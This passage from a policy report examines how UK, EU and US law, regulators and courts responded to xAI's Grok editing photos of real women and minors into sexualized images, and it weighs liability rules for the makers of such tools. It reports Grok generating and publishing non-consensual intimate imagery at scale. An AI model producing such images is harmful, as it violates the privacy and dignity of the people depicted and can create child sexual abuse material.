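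### Bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act

The third British measure is meant to close the gap that Ofcom described. In a further letter to Lord Davies, dated 2 March, Hanson and Levitt said it would let ministers bring unregulated AI services under the act by regulations, without a new act of Parliament. The regulations could require these services to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content and from people using them to commit priority offences. They could also give Ofcom powers to enforce those duties.

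If ministers use the power in that way, it would matter much less whether a picture was made in a thread on X or in the Grok app, because the duties would apply to making the image, before anyone had shared it.

Some members of Parliament wanted to go further immediately. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's online safety, had proposed amendments on chatbots in the House of Lords, and supporters in the Commons argued that unsafe products should be stopped from reaching the market. MPs rejected proposals to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The government argued that regulations would let it consult on new risks and then act quickly.

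Critics disliked the government's version for other reasons. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* noted that it would let ministers amend any provision of the act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, which is a broad power. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, and that these would add complexity to an already too prescriptive law. Fava has a point about tailoring, because much of the act concerns what users post and what services take down, while a private chatbot needs rules on what it will generate.

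The power to make rules has been law since April, but it places no duty on xAI by itself. In October, Woodhouse's overview for the House of Commons Library, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), still described the act as applying to user-to-user and search services. So the gap that Ofcom described in February was apparently still open.

### The Digital Services Act case

The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that, once it does so, national regulators in the EU can no longer enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. The Commission therefore acts for all 27 countries.

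The case rests on Articles 34 and 35. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must do this every year and before deploying a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find.

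The central question is whether X assessed the risk of putting Grok's image tools on its platform before it did so. Suzanne Vergnolle, a French legal scholar, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. The first was due in August 2023, before Grok existed, so only the omissions from the two later reports are significant. X may have made a separate assessment of Grok without publishing it. If X made no such assessment, the Commission has a strong argument under Article 34 without having to establish how many of the images were illegal.

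Article 35 is likely to be more contested. X can argue that it restricted Grok within weeks, and the Commission would have to judge whether the measures in place before and after January were adequate. The CBS and Reuters tests would count against X, although some were of the standalone app, which the DSA case does not cover in the same way as Grok on X.

The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission must send X preliminary findings and let it respond before finding a breach, and the law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures without first going to court, a power Griffiths wanted for Ofcom.

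This case is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025. That fine concerned the misleading design of X's blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It shows that the Commission was prepared to pursue a case against X to a decision, although doing so took two years.

### Privacy regulators and the Paris prosecutors

Privacy law applies to whoever uses a person's data, so privacy regulators do not have to settle which service is covered. The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The investigation can therefore cover xAI, whose image-making Ofcom could not investigate.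 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under EU privacy law, opened its own inquiry the same month. Canada's privacy commissioner issued findings in June. The companies' admission in that case that they had no consent process was damaging, because Canadian law generally requires consent for the use of personal information. In Paris, prosecutors added Grok's sexual deepfakes to a criminal investigation of X that they had begun in 2025 over its algorithms. They searched the company's French offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview in April. A criminal case can lead to penalties for individuals as well as companies, which the platform cases mostly cannot.

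### American pressure

American politicians had attacked European platform regulation before the Grok images appeared. In December 2025, after the €120 million fine, the US government barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH. The Commission condemned the bans and defended the EU's right to make its own rules. In January Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, threatened legislation to impose sanctions on Britain if it blocked X.

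The underlying objection is that foreign regulators are setting limits on speech for American companies, and through them for Americans. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* notes that critics accuse Ofcom of eroding American free-speech law through its enforcement, and that a challenge in another case is before the US courts. The worry has some basis, because a company facing a fine of 10 percent of its worldwide revenue might find it simpler to remove lawful posts everywhere than to run different rules in each country.

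Ofcom responds that the act protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. X's country-by-country limits in January support this. The free-speech objection is also weaker than in a dispute over political posts, because American federal law makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones.

Pressure from Washington could matter more when Ofcom tries to collect a fine. Griffiths told the Lords committee that recovering money from overseas services with no assets in Britain can be particularly hard, and that Ofcom cannot currently obtain a blocking order for non-payment alone. A fine would be easier to collect from X than from an anonymous foreign website, because Ofcom's case is against an Irish company that sells advertising in Europe.

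## Whether the maker of the tool is liable

The law can hold three parties responsible for a nudified picture: the user who asks for it, the platform that spreads it, and the company whose system makes it. Older laws mostly deal with users and platforms, because until recently people had to alter pictures themselves with ordinary editing software. Grok is a hard case because the same corporate group runs the platform and makes the tool. When Grok's account posts an edited picture in a thread, X distributes an image that xAI's model produced.

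The British and EU platform cases mostly concern X as the distributor, and Britain's offence of supplying nudification tools fits specialised apps better than Grok. The EU has since written a rule that expressly covers general-purpose systems.

### The EU's ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. Its only exception is for conduct that national law permits, such as police work or testing a system's safeguards.

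Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a holiday photo has therefore not consented to an edit of it, and a user ticking a box to say she agreed does not count as her consent.

A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system is intended to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the ban if the system, which could be a chatbot or an ordinary image editor, meets two conditions. Such material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

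The recitals, which explain the law and guide its interpretation, list safeguards such as cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test when it produced nudity or sexual acts. Users did not have to modify the tool, and public reports of the problem went back eight months. But the ban did not exist then, and it does not cover all the images involved in the scandal. The recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so some edits might qualify, but a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, like much of what Grok's account posted, would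 not. The ban fits the explicit material from the separate Grok app much better.

The AI Act also does little about individual users. Its ban on using such systems applies to "deployers", a term it defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who nudifies a colleague's photo at home is subject to national criminal law instead.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, a weak deterrent for the kind of business that runs most undressing sites.

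National authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), but Grok is likely to be an exception. Under the amended act, the Commission supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, and its AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The first rule covers Grok on X, and the second probably covers the standalone app. A single regulator could then examine all the ways users had Grok edit photos.

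The Commission has published draft guidelines on how to apply the ban and will take comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### How far Grok drove the ban

The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, before the surge, to simplify the AI Act for companies. The proposal did not ban nudification. The European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March and its final position on 16 June. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two members leading Parliament's work, calling the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" when negotiators reached a deal in May.

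Given the timing, Grok is the most likely reason legislators added a ban on sexual images to a bill about paperwork. However, the recitals do not name Grok. They cite the widespread use of such systems and describe "nudification" apps, which campaigners had complained about for years. Legislators might eventually have banned those apps without the scandal. Grok's influence is easier to see in the clause on missing safeguards, because a ban limited to purpose-built apps would not have covered Grok.

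### The first day of the ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main precaution was to have users confirm, through checkboxes and pop-up warnings, that they had consent.

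The investigation also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of an invented person, to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The law does not prohibit undressing an invented person, so the test does not prove a breach, but the sites had no obvious way of knowing that the person was invented. Mantzarlis concluded that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with real images donated for the purpose.

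Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission had formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Grüne (2026), Austria's Green party, complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. One day is too short to judge the law, but legislators had settled its text in June, and Austria cannot enforce the ban until it names an authority.

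### American federal law

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, including a realistic AI-made one. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

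The act covers little of the maker's role. It does not criminalize creating an image, asking for one or supplying the tool. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes an ordinary bikini edit. Victims cannot sue under it, and the removal duty starts only once a victim has found the picture and reported it. That duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, a description that fits X but fits a chatbot app that shows an image to one person poorly.

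When Grok's account posts the picture, it is unclear who is liable for the publishing offence, because the user asked for the picture but an account that xAI runs published it. Prosecutors would have to show that whoever they charged published it knowingly. That is easier to show for a user who typed the request than for a company whose software replied automatically.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make, share or solicit sexually explicit AI forgeries of them. The Senate passed it without objection on 13 January 2026, at the height of the scandal, and sent it to the House. It would help a victim who can identify the user. A suit against xAI would be harder, because the bill requires the defendant to have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person depicted had not consented. A plaintiff might argue that a company is reckless if it keeps a tool running after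 thousands of complaints, but the court would have to find that it recklessly disregarded her lack of consent to the particular picture.

### Section 230

When victims sue a company in the United States over online content, the company usually invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This generally protects X from a lawsuit over hosting a nudified picture that a user made elsewhere and uploaded. Section 230 does not protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

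The protection applies only if someone else provided the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Plaintiffs argue that xAI is at least partly responsible because its model generated a body that was not in the photo. The argument for xAI is that the user supplied both the photo and the idea, and Grok only carried out the instruction, as a photo filter does.

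The plaintiffs have the better reading of Section 230, because Grok invents the harmful part of the image, whereas a photo filter changes what is already there. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the section, has also said that it does not protect what chatbots generate, although a legislator's later opinion does not bind a court. X's position is stronger when a user makes a picture in the Grok app, downloads it and then posts it on X, because X is then hosting something a user chose to share. The group could therefore be liable for generating an image but protected from liability for hosting it.

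### The lawsuits and the theory of defective design

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleges that Grok is a product with a defective design and was not reasonably safe when xAI released it. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California on 16 March. They allege that a Grok user turned images of them into child sexual abuse material without their knowledge, and they want damages and an order to stop Grok from producing such images. Baltimore sued later that month, alleging breaches of consumer-protection law. All these claims remain unproven.

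In a typical design-defect case, the plaintiff must show that the product carried a foreseeable risk and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. Foreseeability looks easier to prove, given the reports from May 2025 onward. Plaintiffs can cite the rival chatbots that declined such requests in January as evidence of an alternative design. xAI's own later restrictions may be less useful to them, because federal courts generally do not admit a later fix as proof that the original design was defective.

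The theory also offers a way around Section 230, because it concerns the company's engineering, not its role as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because the claim concerned the app's design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed where they concerned defects in the app. Both cases involved deaths, whereas the victims of Grok's edits mostly suffered harm to their privacy, reputation and mental health, which product-liability law has traditionally been slower to compensate.

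xAI's general answer is that users are responsible. It has also told a court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That describes the tool after months of changes and does not settle whether the design was reasonable in January. Against St. Clair, xAI brought its own suit in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. That is an argument about which court should hear the case, and would not help against a victim who had never accepted the terms.

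Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make fake sexualized images of her. Under English law, her claim depends on whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and whether that outweighs xAI's freedom of expression. She would not have to prove that Grok is a defective product. xAI could argue that an invented picture reveals no private information, but English courts have accepted that false information can be private too.

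American state officials have also put pressure on xAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the company on 14 January and two days later sent it a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the sexualized images. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general sent a letter calling on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. Neither letter was a finding that xAI had broken the law. Some states, including Virginia, have since gone to court.

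### Minnesota's law and the First Amendment

Minnesota has gone furthest in putting the duty on makers. Its law, which took effect on 1 August, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS, reports that the bill passed the state Senate unanimously and that all but one House member supported it.

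xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech because of its content. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker, shows that Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. His main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing and had not shown irreparable harm.

Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He wrote of the "undisputed harm" from nudification technology but called the constitutional issues "complex", as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. xAI had told him it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because it feared fines. This supports xAI's claim that the law discourages lawful uses, but also suggests that the company can switch off the features in one state.

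On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is a poor guide to how the court will finally rule. Minnesota says the law is narrowly tailored to non-consensual sexual images, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). But a judge may ask why a company with good filters should be liable for the rare image that gets through. The EU's version deals with this by requiring only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

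### What rule makers should face

People who want to ban the capability outright argue that a maker cannot verify consent, because it receives only a photo and a request and cannot ask the woman in the photo. They also argue that an image does its damage as soon as others see it, so later remedies come too late. McNamara made a similar case for the EU's ban, saying that it would stop the abuse "at source". The problem with banning the capability is that a model that can change a jacket into a raincoat can already do most of what is required to remove the jacket. A strict ban could also affect medical images and pictures that adults make of themselves. The EU regulation avoids these problems by letting companies develop the capability and restricting what they put on the market.

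The argument for making companies liable for missing safeguards is practical. One change to Grok's filters affects every request, while police have to pursue users individually, and many users are anonymous or abroad. Rival chatbots refuse such requests, which suggests that the precaution is affordable, at least for a large company. Critics reply that filters also block lawful pictures, and that fear of a fine will make companies filter too much. Some over-blocking will happen, but it usually means that someone has to find another way to make a lawful nude, which seems less harmful than having classmates or colleagues pass around a fake nude of you.

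Those who would enforce existing law first can point out that most of the leading sites were still up on the ban's first day, and that another statute would not have taken them down. This argument is good for specialised sites but weaker for Grok, because the laws in force in January had gaps. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or had links to deepfake pornography online. They argue that EU law acts only after the harm, relies on victims to report it, and puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms even though most of the material is on small sites.

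xAI's preferred rule would punish users and leave general-purpose tools alone. It follows a familiar principle, since nobody sues the maker of a camera or of Photoshop over what a customer does with it. The user is also the only party who intends to humiliate a particular person. But Photoshop leaves the work to the user. Grok did the work itself, in seconds, and then published the result. Punishing users is also compatible with a duty on makers, just as a drunk driver's guilt does not excuse a carmaker for faulty brakes.

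Laws often use standards like "reasonable and adequate," and a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date. The objection is that a company cannot know in advance what will satisfy such a standard, although a mistake could cost 7 percent of turnover. The EU's text is also ambiguous. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals accept ones that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. These two tests could lead to different results at Grok's scale. If users made 1.8 million requests in nine days and a filter missed one in a thousand, it would let through 1,800 images. The Commission's guidelines would be more useful if they specified how to measure a failure rate and what rate is too high.

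### Three test cases

An app that its maker sells for undressing people is the easiest case. Every position in the debate, including xAI's, allows action against it because it is not a general-purpose tool. The EU's ban covers such an app because of its intended purpose, and a consent checkbox is unlikely to exempt it, since the recitals call for reliable collection and proof of consent from the person shown. The remaining difficulty is finding the operator and enforcing a penalty. Shultz and colleagues therefore propose duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars, which are easier to find than a company behind an offshore site.

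The positions lead to different results for a general image editor with weak filters, which is what Grok appeared to be in January. A users-only rule would leave the maker free to keep the filters weak. A ban on the capability might force it to withdraw an editor that people mostly use for harmless pictures. Liability for missing safeguards fits best here, because the company would have to fix the fault but could keep the product. The rule would have to cover more than nudity, though, because the EU and Minnesota laws, as written, would allow an editor that refuses all nudity to put any stranger in a bikini.

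The maker of an open-weight model lets others download and run it. If a user removes the safeguards from their own copy, the original developer cannot see the misuse or reverse it. Under the EU's test, the developer would usually not be liable if the change was a "significant technical modification", and under the recitals, open-source release is a factor in which corrections are reasonable. A person who offers the altered model to others as a service can become liable as its provider. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudification sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The site is the obvious target in such a case, and Alibaba's liability would depend on whether the released model could nudify photos without much alteration. The hardest case is a small add-on file that removes the safeguards and takes a minute to install.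 The change may be significant in its effect but trivial to make, and Article 5 does not specify whether significance depends on the effect or the effort.
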